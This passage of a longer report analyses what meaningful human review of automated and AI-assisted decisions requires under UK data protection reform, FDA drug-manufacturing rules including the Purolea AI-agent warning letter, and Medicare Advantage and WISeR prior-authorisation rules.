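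Article 22B keeps two restrictions. The first applies to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, even in part. An organisation may make these solely by automated means only if the person has explicitly consented, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The second prevents an organisation from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes that Parliament approved in advance, to support a solely automated decision.

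Article 22D lets a UK minister make regulations declaring that a described practice does, or does not, amount to meaningful human involvement. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could therefore decide a question that in the EU belongs to the courts, and could set a low bar for review.

The same Act has separate rules for the police and for the intelligence services. Police forces can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if nobody asks them to. For the intelligence services, a decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. On that wording, an unused opportunity seems to be enough, so a decision would fall outside the rule even if an officer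 clicked "accept" without reading it.

The UK also seems to be moving away from EU law on what counts as a decision. The ICO's 2026 draft excludes cases in which software applies a rule that a human has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. The AEPD quotes an older ICO example of an automated decision, in which a factory worker's pay followed directly from productivity data. In the 2026 draft, the worker's pay instead depends on a system that predicts productivity. The speed-camera fine that the Covington lawyers use as an example would be an automated decision in the EU but might not be one under the ICO's approach.

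The EU and UK may also assign responsibility differently. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU treated the supplier of a score as the decision-maker. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) describes the ICO as placing responsibility on the organisation that uses the output to decide about someone, even if a vendor built the tool.

### Draft guidance and a promised code

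The March criteria are a draft, though they are the best indication of how the regulator will read the new articles. The ICO's consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in August Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, the regulator's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The regulator plans to withdraw its older guidance, written for the law before the reform, only when the new version is final, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

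A statutory code of practice will carry more weight because, once it is in effect, courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases and the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare one on AI and automated decision-making, including the use of children's data. Arnold & Porter does not expect it to take effect until 2027. The code may also cover AI agents. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the regulator asked for evidence about them to inform the code, on subjects including logging and legal responsibility.

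### What the ICO found in recruitment

Alongside its draft, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study of how employers use automated tools to choose among job applicants. Officials spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (37, according to the law firm Pannone Corporate in *Making automated decisions during recruitment*). The main finding was that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions, though most of them believed they were not.

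The employers typically used software to score written applications, games, tests or interviews. A hiring manager then saw the scores and chose who went through, so the employers described the software as decision support. In the chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. A person assessed the high scorers, but low scorers often got only a click from a manager or no human involvement at all.

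Because the test applies to each person, a single stage of a recruitment exercise could contain both kinds of decision. An employer cannot defend the way it rejected some candidates by pointing to the care it took over the successful ones.

Employers had not put the Article 22C safeguards in place because they did not think they were making automated decisions. Many did have ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considered a good start. The ICO wrote to the employers concerned with recommendations and a deadline, and by publication 16 had agreed to act, according to the chapter *Next steps*.

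The study cannot show how common the problem is across the economy. Employers took part voluntarily, the ICO did not audit them, and the study examined procedures without tracing what happened to any applicant. But it casts doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67 per cent said they checked them significantly. The assessment also suggests that few businesses report automated decision-making because many of their systems retain some human involvement. In recruitment, at least, part of the explanation is that employers are mistaken about what their managers do.

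### The same sift, done twice

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 3,000 applications for 60 graduate jobs. Software marks each applicant's written answers and sorts the applicants into 400 green, 800 amber and 1,800 red. The figures are invented, but the sorting follows a case study in the ICO report. One hiring manager has two working weeks, or 80 hours, to choose whom to interview. She has been trained to review everyone.

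If she divided her time evenly, she would have 96 seconds per applicant. She sensibly concentrates on the green group, reads some of the amber group's answers and glances down the red list before rejecting everyone on it. The log records 1,800 rejections in half an hour, or one a second.

She has the authority to advance a red applicant and can open the answers with one click, but she spent too little time on these applicants and never read their answers. If nobody has told her what the score measures or when it goes wrong, she also lacks the competence to review it. The rejection of each red applicant is therefore solely automated. The decisions on green applicants had meaningful human involvement because she read and weighed their answers.

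The following year, the chain keeps the same software and scores but changes the work around them. It first asks applicants whether they have the legal right to work in the UK, and 600 do not. Software can remove these people because, as the ICO explains in the chapter *Key findings*, it regards enforcing a fixed requirement like this as applying a rule, not making a decision. Six recruiters, trained on the tool's known weaknesses, divide the remaining 2,400 applications. At six minutes per application, the work takes 240 hours, or one full week per recruiter. They read each applicant's answers and CV alongside the score, and can put a red applicant through without asking anyone. Either way, they write down a short reason before any rejection goes out. A manager later checks a tenth of the decisions to make sure no recruiter is merely copying the colours.

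This version should pass, even if the recruiters rejected nearly all the same people. Under the ICO's criteria, a reviewer must have a chance to influence the outcome and use it properly, but there is no minimum number of changes. Six minutes is still open to argument because no authority has published a figure for review time, and an application with a long written assessment would need more.

The second version takes three times as many hours as the first. In the UK the chain could instead keep the first version and admit that software rejects the red group. It would have to tell those 1,800 people so, explain which factors counted, and offer each a human review. If one in twenty asked and each review took half an hour, the reviews would take 45 hours on top of the manager's 80, though applicants who did not ask would get no human assessment. A chain in the Netherlands would first need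 consent, contractual necessity or an authorising law, and the ICO considers consent and contract unlikely to be an appropriate basis for using personal data in most recruitment. The UK chain could not use this option if the software's marks drew on sensitive data, such as an applicant's account of an illness, unless it met one of the conditions in Article 22B.

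## What must a drug maker's quality unit review?

US drug manufacturing law specifies who must do the review, whereas data protection law lets a bank or an employer choose who reviews an automated decision, and a court may later find that it chose badly. Every maker of finished drugs must have a quality control unit, now usually called the quality unit, which must approve ingredients, procedures and finished batches before they are used or released. FDA wrote these rules in 1978 with human authors and paper records in mind, but the unit must give a procedure the same review whether a chemist or an AI agent wrote it.

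### The unit's authority

eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), the government's online copy of Part 211, gives the text in force in June 2026.

Section 211.22 gives the quality unit the authority to accept or reject everything used to make a drug, from ingredients to labels, as well as the finished product. The unit can also review production records to make sure that there were no errors, or that any errors were fully investigated. Under paragraph (c), it must approve or reject all procedures and specifications "impacting on the identity, strength, quality, and purity" of the drug. A specification is a requirement for a material, such as a range for the amount of active ingredient.

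Section 211.100 requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve production procedures, and the quality unit must then review and approve them too. Every later change goes through the same steps. Section 211.160 sets similar requirements for laboratory specifications, sampling plans and test methods.

A single employee can be the whole quality unit, because Part 210 defines the unit as any person or part of the organisation that the firm has made responsible for quality control. Section 211.25 still requires that employee, like others who make drugs, to have the education, training or experience the job demands and to receive continuing training in CGMP. The firm must also employ enough qualified people to do and supervise the work, so understaffing can itself be a violation.

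### One batch, from master record to release

Suppose a company makes 1 per cent hydrocortisone cream in 300-kilogram batches, each enough for 10,000 tubes of 30 grams. The example is invented, but the steps follow Part 211.

A drug maker writes a master production and control record for each product and batch size before making the first batch. Section 211.186 lists nine things the record must contain, including the weight of each ingredient, the expected yield, specimen labels and complete instructions. One person prepares, dates and signs it, and a second person independently checks, dates and signs it. The regulation calls for full handwritten signatures, but FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), which is non-binding guidance, allows electronic ones if controls tie the signature securely to the record.

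The company also has to validate the process before it sells any cream, which means collecting evidence that the process can make a good product every time. It might make several full batches and test samples from different parts of the mixer to see whether the hydrocortisone is evenly spread.

When a delivery of hydrocortisone arrives, the quality unit keeps it out of use until someone has tested it and the unit has released it. The company may rely on the supplier's report for purity and strength if it periodically validates the supplier's results, but it must always run at least one test of its own to confirm that the powder is hydrocortisone.

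Production starts with a copy of the master record, which becomes the batch record. Someone checks the copy for accuracy, dates it and signs it. A worker weighs out the hydrocortisone, and a second person confirms that the quality unit released it, the weight is right and the container is correctly identified. One person then adds each ingredient to the mixer while another verifies it. The quality unit approves or rejects the mixed cream before it goes into tubes.

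Filling produces 9,700 tubes, or 97 per cent of the theoretical yield. One person calculates this figure and another verifies it. If the master record allows 95 to 101 per cent, the batch passes. If filling produced only 9,200 tubes, the company would have to investigate the shortfall and any other batches that might share its cause.

The laboratory then tests the cream, checking the identity and strength of the hydrocortisone among other things. The analyst signs or initials each test, and a second person signs to confirm reviewing the original records. Finally, the quality unit reviews all the production and control records and decides whether to release the batch. eCFR's *Production record review* shows that this last requirement, Section 211.192, was unchanged in August 2026.

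| Stage | Who signs or approves | What that attests | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master record | Author and independent checker sign | A second person checked this version | 211.186 |
| Procedures and specifications | Quality unit approves | The methods and limits are suitable for this drug | 211.22, 211.100, 211.160 |
| Each delivery of an ingredient | Quality unit releases | The material met its specification | 211.84 |
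| Copy for this batch | One person signs | The copy matches the master record | 211.188 |
| Weighing, mixing and other significant steps | Record names who did the step and who supervised or checked it | The step took place as recorded | 211.101, 211.188 |
| Equipment cleaning | Cleaner and checker sign or initial a log | Someone did the cleaning and someone else checked it | 211.182 |
| Mixed cream | Quality unit approves | The samples met the limits | 211.110 |
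| Yield | One person calculates, another verifies | The figure is correct | 211.103 |
| Laboratory tests | Analyst and second person sign or initial | The original records are accurate, complete and meet the standards | 211.194 |
| Release | Quality unit approves | The firm followed its approved procedures | 211.192 |

The regulation does not require a signature at every stage, and Section 211.192 does not mention one for the release. But in its 2018 guidance, FDA expects a record that ties each review to one identifiable person, so staff cannot share a login when they approve records. The guidance also treats an email authorising a release as a CGMP record, which inspectors may read.

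Most of these signatures confirm only a narrow fact. The person who checks the weighing confirms that the container holds 3 kilograms, as the record says, but not that 3 kilograms is the right amount. Nearly every check during production compares the work with the master record, so those checks cannot reveal a mistake in the master record. If the master record omits a test for bacteria, ten people can sign truthfully even though nobody did that test on the cream.

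### What the reviewer must be able to see

FDA's guidance is more specific about laboratory data than about most other records because software lets an analyst change a result after the test. Suppose a cream may contain at most 0.10 per cent of an impurity, and the instrument first reports 0.12 per cent. The analyst then adjusts how the software measures the peak on the chart, and the result drops to 0.08 per cent. A reviewer given only the final printout would see a passing result and approve the batch.

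The 2018 guidance expects reviewers to examine the audit trail, a secure log of who created, changed or deleted data and when. It compares this to checking crossed-out entries on paper records. If the firm discards a test result as invalid, the quality unit should still receive the original result and the investigation that justified discarding it. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* adds that a printed chart does not count as a true copy, because it generally leaves out the audit trail and the settings used. Staff may use the printout for some reviews, but the electronic record must remain available to them.

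When the regulation sets a time for reviewing data, such as before release, someone must review the audit trail, the log of changes to that data, at the same time. For other logs, such as an instrument's operating status, the firm can set the review frequency according to risk.

### When a computer may do the checking

Section 211.68 allows computers in drug manufacturing if the firm regularly checks that they work. The firm must also check the accuracy of their inputs and outputs, but it can set the amount of checking according to the system's complexity and reliability. No other part of the regulation comes closer to allowing less human review of a more reliable system.

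Some companies petitioned FDA to drop the requirement to check inputs and outputs for systems they had already validated. FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1982) explains that FDA refused because errors still occurred in validated systems, through faulty data entry, programming or equipment, and too little checking had led to several recalls. But FDA also said that firms need not check every input and output, and it deliberately did not specify how much they must check.

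Automated equipment can also replace one of the two people at some stages. If it weighs and adds the hydrocortisone, only one person needs to check that it did so properly. The same applies to calculating yield, cleaning equipment and checking the significant steps of a batch. The list in Section 211.68 does not include the independent check of the master record, the second review of laboratory records or the quality unit's review before release. Software may help with those tasks, but this provision does not allow it to replace a person.

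FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability To Hardware and Software* generally treats the physical computer as equipment and the application software as a record. FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Source Code for Process Control Application Programs* explains that a program controlling a mixer contains the instructions that would otherwise be in the master record, which someone must review and approve before use. Advance approval works for a program with fixed steps, but if an AI agent chose the mixing steps as it went along, the quality unit would have no complete set of instructions to approve beforehand.

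### Review by exception

An automated plant produces far more data than one that keeps paper records. If the mixer logs its temperature every ten seconds for four hours, the batch record contains 1,440 readings from that sensor alone. Under review by exception, the quality unit looks only at the readings outside the approved limits. Bosshard, Schneider and Fretz, in *Manufacturing Execution Systems Electronic Batch Records*, describe systems that report only exceptions and deviations, so nobody normally reviews the rest. They consider this acceptable if the firm has fully validated the process, the equipment and the systems.

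That is the opinion of three industry authors, and FDA's position is less explicit. Section 211.192 requires the quality unit to review "all" production and control records. The 2018 guidance repeats this requirement and does not mention review by exception. According to Axendia's *FDA Debunks Industry Myths on Electronic Batch Records and Review by Exceptions* (2021), doubts about FDA's attitude had kept many companies from using review by exception. Axendia interviewed an FDA official, Francisco Vicenty, to dispel those doubts, but an interview does not bind the agency.

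The best support in FDA's own documents is a policy guide first issued in 1982, FDA's *Computerized Drug Processing; Identification of "Persons" on Batch Production and Control Records* (1982). Companies had asked how to name the person who checked a step when a computer had checked it. FDA answered that a computer might provide as much assurance as a person or more, in which case the record need not show every check. The company has to meet these conditions:

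- It documents that the program contains adequate checks and how the program performs.
- It validates the program.
- The batch record shows specific checks at the first step, the last step and any point where the process can branch.
- The company can demonstrate that the computer examines the same conditions as a human checker would, at least as accurately.

The guide concerns the checking of individual steps under Section 211.188, and firms that review by exception apply its reasoning to the review before release. They can argue that the computer has already compared all 1,440 readings with the limits, so the quality unit can review the result of that comparison, investigate the exceptions and approve the batch. On a stricter reading of "all", someone in the unit would have to look at every reading. The firms' argument is more sensible, because a person scanning 1,440 numbers is more likely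 than the software to miss one that is too high. But companies relying on this interpretation should know that it is not written in the regulation.

To use this method, the company must validate the mixing process by showing that it makes good cream whenever the readings stay within limits. It must also validate the software for this particular use. The 2018 guidance explains that testing a manufacturing software platform in general does not show that a given master record in it contains the right calculations. The amount of validation should match the risk.

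Suppose the cream separates above 75 degrees, but the master record mistakenly allows 80. The system will pass every batch mixed at 78 degrees, and the reviewer will see no exceptions. A sensor that reads three degrees too low could hide the same problem, so the regular calibration required by Section 211.68 is especially important here. Reviewing by exception saves time on each batch, but it makes a careful review of the master record more important.

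The method also works only where software can recognise an exception. Software can flag a temperature outside the limits, but not a written procedure that omits a necessary step, because the omission produces no reading.

### The Purolea letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab used AI agents to write its manufacturing documents, and missing steps were part of the problem there. FDA inspected the company's plant in Livonia, Michigan, from 28 to 30 October 2025 and sent warning letter 320-26-58 on 2 April 2026. The owner had told investigators that the company used the agents to help it comply with FDA's rules.

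One of the two violations in the letter's section on AI was the failure to review the documents, which broke Section 211.22(c). FDA did not object to using AI as an aid in writing them, but said the firm had to make sure they were accurate and "actually compliant with CGMP". Correcting the spelling and confirming that a document looks professional does not meet that requirement. A reviewer of a master record would at least have to compare it with the nine items in Section 211.186, recalculate the weights and check that the tests are the ones the product needs.

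Purolea's other violation was selling drugs without validating its process. FDA told the owner that Section 211.100 required validation, a rule she said her AI agent had never mentioned.

A newcomer could easily miss the requirement to validate the manufacturing process, because Section 211.100 does not contain the word "validation". The section requires procedures "designed to assure" that a drug has the identity, strength, quality and purity it is supposed to have, and FDA reads this as requiring proof that the process works. The word "validate" does appear in Section 211.110, which covers controls during production. A trained quality specialist would know FDA's reading, so the reviewer needs the CGMP training that Section 211.25 requires as well as the authority to sign.

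For any future use of AI at Purolea, FDA requires an authorised member of the quality unit to clear an agent's recommendations as well as its documents. This is broader than Section 211.22(c), which covers only procedures and specifications that affect the drug's quality. Read literally, FDA's condition would cover even recommendations that nobody intends to follow.

A later statement by Michael Davis, acting director of FDA's drug centre, narrows this slightly. He said the review must come before anyone acts on the output, and he called for an "expert" reviewer where the letter's word is "authorized", according to *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article by the law firm Epstein Becker Green in National Law Review. His remarks have no legal force, but they suggest that the agency did not intend the condition for Purolea alone.

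In the letter, FDA treated the agents' documents like any other draft that the quality unit has to approve. It did not cite Section 211.68, under which the amount of checking varies with a system's reliability. Epstein Becker Green asks whether a company could review less as it proves its AI tool more reliable. Section 211.22(c) covers "all" procedures and specifications, so it gives little support for skipping any of them altogether. It is less clear whether an approver must read every line with equal care, because the regulation does not define how thorough approval has to be.

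Purolea is a poor case for settling that question. It was a small company, and FDA had plenty of other reasons to send a warning letter:

- Investigators found insects, filth and leaves in the plant, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors.
- The company released products without testing them for microbes and did not adequately test its ingredients.
- Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.
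- It sold products for shingles and genital herpes without the necessary FDA approval.

A commercial database, Global Key Solutions' *FDA Inspection 1289272*, lists six provisions cited after the October inspection. They include Section 211.100(a) but not Section 211.22(c), which suggests that FDA added the charge of failing to review AI documents when it prepared the letter.

No court has tested the letter's reasoning either. Purolea had stopped production before the letter arrived, so the condition about future AI use may never apply to it. The letter shows that FDA will act when nobody competent reviews an AI agent's documents. It indicates much less about how FDA would treat a large manufacturer whose trained quality staff read some AI-written procedures closely and others quickly.

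### FDA's unfinished guidance on AI

FDA had been considering AI in manufacturing for several years before the letter. Its 2023 discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing*, sought comments and was expressly not a statement of policy. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on using AI to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. According to an FDA bulletin, the draft guidance drew on more than 800 comments on the manufacturing paper and a companion paper about drug development.

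The draft covers some uses of AI in manufacturing. According to DLA Piper (2025), it excludes AI that only streamlines operations, such as drafting a regulatory submission, without affecting patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A master production record affects drug quality, so that exclusion would not cover it. But the draft concerns AI that supports regulatory decisions, and a company writes most of its procedures for its own staff, so the draft offers little help to a quality unit that must approve AI-written procedures.

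In January 2026 Tina Kiang, who directs the FDA division responsible for manufacturing regulations and guidance, told a conference that humans are ultimately responsible for decisions based on AI outputs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*). In February FDA's *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) listed a planned draft on AI and machine learning quality considerations in manufacturing. In July the agency added a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). Software assurance means establishing that a system is fit for its intended use, so the supplement could directly affect how much validation an AI tool needs.

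Neither had appeared by 20 October 2026, the latest date in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*. FDA does not have to publish everything on its agenda, and a first version would be a draft for comment. The EU is further along and has a draft annex on AI to its manufacturing rules.

Epstein Becker Green argues that the value of FDA's guidance will depend on how precisely it describes human responsibilities and adequate validation. The firm also suggests that FDA might set up a voluntary programme to assess AI tools, so that manufacturers would not each have to validate the same product. For now, quality staff have little reason to review less, because they could be held responsible if an AI-written procedure is wrong.

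## What must a Medicare Advantage plan do before it denies care?

A Medicare Advantage plan may approve care without a clinician looking at the request, but a clinician must review the request before the plan can deny care as medically unnecessary. By contrast, a drug maker's quality unit must review a procedure whether it ends up approving or rejecting it.

Medicare Advantage plans have a financial reason to deny care, because Medicare pays them a set monthly amount for each member and, within limits, they keep what they do not spend. Many services need prior authorisation, meaning the plan must agree to cover them before the patient receives them. Software can compare authorisation requests with the coverage rules, or use the records of earlier patients to predict how much care someone will need.

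### The grounds for refusing care

Section 422.101 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits the grounds on which a plan can deny care. eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections* gives the text in force on 9 July 2026. Paragraph (b) requires a plan to follow the coverage rules of traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. These rules include national coverage decisions, the written decisions of local Medicare contractors, and the general conditions for services such as nursing-facility care. Paragraph (c) bars a plan from denying basic benefits based on any other criteria.

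A plan may write its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, for example because a rule is too general to apply consistently. It must base them on widely used treatment guidelines or good clinical studies, and publish them with the evidence and its reasoning. If the criteria add detail to a general rule, the plan must also show that their clinical benefits are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed care.

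Paragraph (c) also requires the plan to consider the coverage criteria, the member's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes in every decision on medical necessity. The plan must involve its medical director where appropriate. The regulation specifies which records a reviewer should read, whereas data protection law leaves organisations to work that out.

Neither paragraph mentions AI, so a plan must meet the same test whether it used AI or a printed checklist to reach the denial. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) adopted the current version in April 2023, and it has applied to coverage since 1 January 2024.

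### A clinician for refusals only

Under section 422.566(d), if a plan expects to refuse a request wholly or partly on medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the plan issues it. According to FindLaw's copy, *Organization determinations*, the reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence to practise and enough expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. The 2023 changes tied that expertise to the kind of service at issue. The reviewer could be a suitably qualified nurse or physiotherapist rather than a doctor.

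The rule covers partial refusals too. If a doctor asks for 20 therapy visits and the software would allow 12, a clinician has to review the request before the plan approves only 12.

If the software would allow all 20, the plan can approve them at once. A wrong approval mostly costs money, whereas a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without treatment, so the rule directs scarce clinicians' time to refusals. It also lets plans handle easy cases faster. Plans bear some risk from automatic approvals, because once a plan has approved a service in advance, Section 422.138 generally stops it from later denying coverage as medically unnecessary, unless it has good cause to reopen the decision or there is reliable evidence of fraud.

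If software approves the clear cases, clinicians see only the requests it has marked as doubtful, and they may come to expect that most of these should be denied.

A member who disagrees with a refusal can ask the plan for a reconsideration. Under Section 422.590 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Timeframes and responsibility for reconsiderations*, nobody who took part in the original decision may conduct it. If the plan refused on grounds of medical necessity, the new decision-maker must be a physician with expertise in a field appropriate to the service, whereas another health professional could make the original decision. For a standard request for services, the section gives the plan up to 30 calendar days, or less if the patient's health requires it. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the member to ask.

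The regulations specify who reviews, when, and which records count, but they are less clear about the reviewer's power. Section 422.562 makes the plan's medical director, who must be a physician, responsible for the clinical accuracy of these decisions, but Section 422.566(d) does not expressly protect a nurse who overrules the software. It also does not set a minimum time per case or require a record of what the reviewer read.

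### What CMS has said about algorithms

Insurers asked CMS whether the 2023 rules stopped them from using algorithms or AI. CMS answered on 6 February 2024 in a memo to all plans, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). The memo is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets those rules.

Plans may use software to assist with coverage decisions but remain responsible for what it does. An algorithm does not comply with Section 422.101(c) if it decides coverage from a larger data set instead of the individual patient's history, physician's recommendations or clinical notes. A plan also cannot rely on an algorithm alone to deny a hospital admission or downgrade it to an observation stay, which Medicare pays for differently.

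The memo's main example is care after a hospital stay. Software may predict how long a patient will need this care, but the plan cannot end coverage on that prediction alone. The patient must no longer qualify for the care when it stops, and CMS says the plan can establish this only by reassessing the patient before sending the notice of termination.

In the memo, CMS also says that AI may not change a plan's published criteria over time, because those criteria are fixed, and that a predictive tool may not apply criteria the plan has never published. For example, if a model learned that patients who live with a spouse usually go home sooner, and the plan started refusing them longer stays, the plan would in effect have adopted marriage as a new criterion, which appears in no Medicare rule. CMS also told plans to check their tools for bias before using them.

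The memo does not say who should reassess the patient or whether that person must visit. A plan could presumably rely on recent notes from the facility if they describe the patient's current condition.

### A predicted discharge date

Suppose an 84-year-old woman has surgery for a broken hip and moves to a nursing facility for daily physiotherapy. Her plan enters her age, diagnosis and mobility into a program that compares her with earlier patients and predicts a 17-day stay. This example is invented, but plans do use tools of this kind.

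The plan has done nothing wrong so far. Its staff can use the date to order a walking frame, book a home nurse and ask her daughter when she can visit.

On day 15 the woman can walk ten metres with help and cannot manage stairs. Her therapist recommends two more weeks. The plan still sends a notice that coverage will end on day 17, because that is the date in the system. This termination is unlawful because the plan based it on other people's recoveries, contrary to Section 422.101(c), and no clinician reviewed it, contrary to Section 422.566(d).

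A signature alone would not correct this. If a physician employed by the plan saw a screen with the predicted date and today's date and clicked to confirm, the plan could argue that it had met Section 422.566(d), which requires only that a clinician review the decision. But the decision would still breach Section 422.101(c), because it would not rest on the woman's history and notes. Together, the two provisions rule out token review, though neither uses the term.

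Now suppose the plan asks the facility for its latest notes on day 15, and they show a faster recovery. She walks 60 metres alone with a frame, climbs a flight of stairs and has only simple exercises left. Medicare covers a stay like hers while she needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can practically get it only in a facility. A physiotherapist working for the plan compares the notes with that standard and concludes that she no longer meets it. The plan gives her at least two days' notice, and coverage ends on day 17.

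This termination is lawful even though it falls on the date the software predicted. The prediction may have prompted the plan to look at her case, but the plan ended coverage because of her condition on day 15. If the notes had described the slower recovery, the plan would have had to keep paying.

She can challenge either termination through a fast appeal to a quality improvement organisation, an outside body under contract with Medicare. Under the standard notice, she has until noon on the day before coverage ends to appeal. CMS explained in the memo that the plan must then prove that ending coverage is correct and give a specific, detailed explanation. Stating that the model predicted 17 days would not meet that requirement.

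But if she stays in the facility during the appeal and loses, she has to pay for the extra days herself. At an illustrative $400 a day, a week would cost $2,800, so some families will take the patient home instead.

### Proposals, deadlines and a state law

In late 2024 CMS proposed regulations for the 2026 plan year that would have required plans to provide services equitably whether a person or an automated system made the decision. The proposal mainly addressed discrimination and would not have changed the clinician's role. In April 2025, after a change of administration, CMS published the final rule without the AI provisions and said it would consider whether to regulate AI later. As of July 2026, Section 422.101(b) and (c) contained nothing about AI.

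Since January 2026, CMS has generally required plans to decide standard prior authorisation requests within seven calendar days, down from 14, and urgent ones within 72 hours. Plans must also give a specific reason for each denial and publish yearly figures on approvals, denials and appeals. If a plan misses its deadline, the member can treat the delay as a denial and appeal.

Some states have gone further than CMS by addressing AI directly. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issue may make that decision. The tool must also use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, much as the federal rule requires.

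But Californians in Medicare Advantage plans probably cannot rely on SB 1120, because it governs coverage decisions, and federal standards for these plans override state laws except those on licensing and solvency. SB 1120 mainly protects people with other kinds of state-regulated insurance.

### WISeR: the same asymmetry in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has long required prior authorisation for only a few services. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a six-year pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which extends the requirement to more than a dozen procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The procedures include epidural steroid injections and implanted nerve stimulators. Private technology companies, which CMS encouraged to use AI, review the requests.

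CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) explicitly lets companies use technology to approve a request, but requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The Medicare Advantage rule mentions only refusals, so readers have to infer that plans may automate approvals. The WISeR clinician requirement binds companies through their agreements with CMS and is not a regulation.

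A doctor whose request fails can resubmit it as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The doctor may also skip prior authorisation, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The companies have a financial interest in the outcome of their reviews. They receive a share of the spending that their reviews avert, while Medicare's ordinary contractors are paid the cost of doing reviews, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). CMS reduces a company's payments for poor quality scores. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, according to Hanson's Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026). That second safeguard depends on patients appealing, which few Medicare Advantage members do.

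Most of the public evidence about how the pilot works comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS to obtain. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the first 1,000 or so pages show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. EFF published over 800 more pages in October, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports further problems in them. Although EFF's summaries are those of a critic that campaigns for stronger limits on such systems, the documents are the government's own.

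CMS sent letters confronting four of the six companies between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to issue an initial decision within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters by late February. Innovaccer missed an extended deadline for its online portal in Ohio, and CMS threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems and a short start-up period, and said neither had affected its clinical reviews.

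CMS's letter to Virtix Health, in Washington, comes closest to addressing whether anyone was reviewing properly. In it, CMS mentions blank or incomplete decision letters and patterns of denials that made it doubt whether the company was following its guidance. The released records contain no written reply from Virtix. Hanson points out that the letters do not establish that anyone lost medically necessary care.

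A rule that requires clinician review only for refusals is weak against delays. While a request sits in a queue for 23 days, the patient goes without the procedure, but no clinician has to review the request because nobody has refused it. Washington's state hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals in April and found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks, whereas patients used to have the whole procedure within about two. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports similar accounts from doctors and patients, including one description of the trial as "horrendous". California's law is better suited to this problem because it prohibits AI from delaying care as well as denying it.

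The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. That allowed a vote on repeal, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up the resolution. A House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot in June, but the bill stalled. The temporary funding law that left WISeR running expires on 11 December, so Congress could still add a ban to the next one. CMS has also postponed two of the procedures planned for the pilot, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time to prepare, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

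### The nH Predict lawsuits

The best-known dispute over software in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool much like the one in the broken hip example. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, built it from the records of about six million patients to estimate how many days of care a new patient should need. In November 2023 the families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, summarises the case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026).

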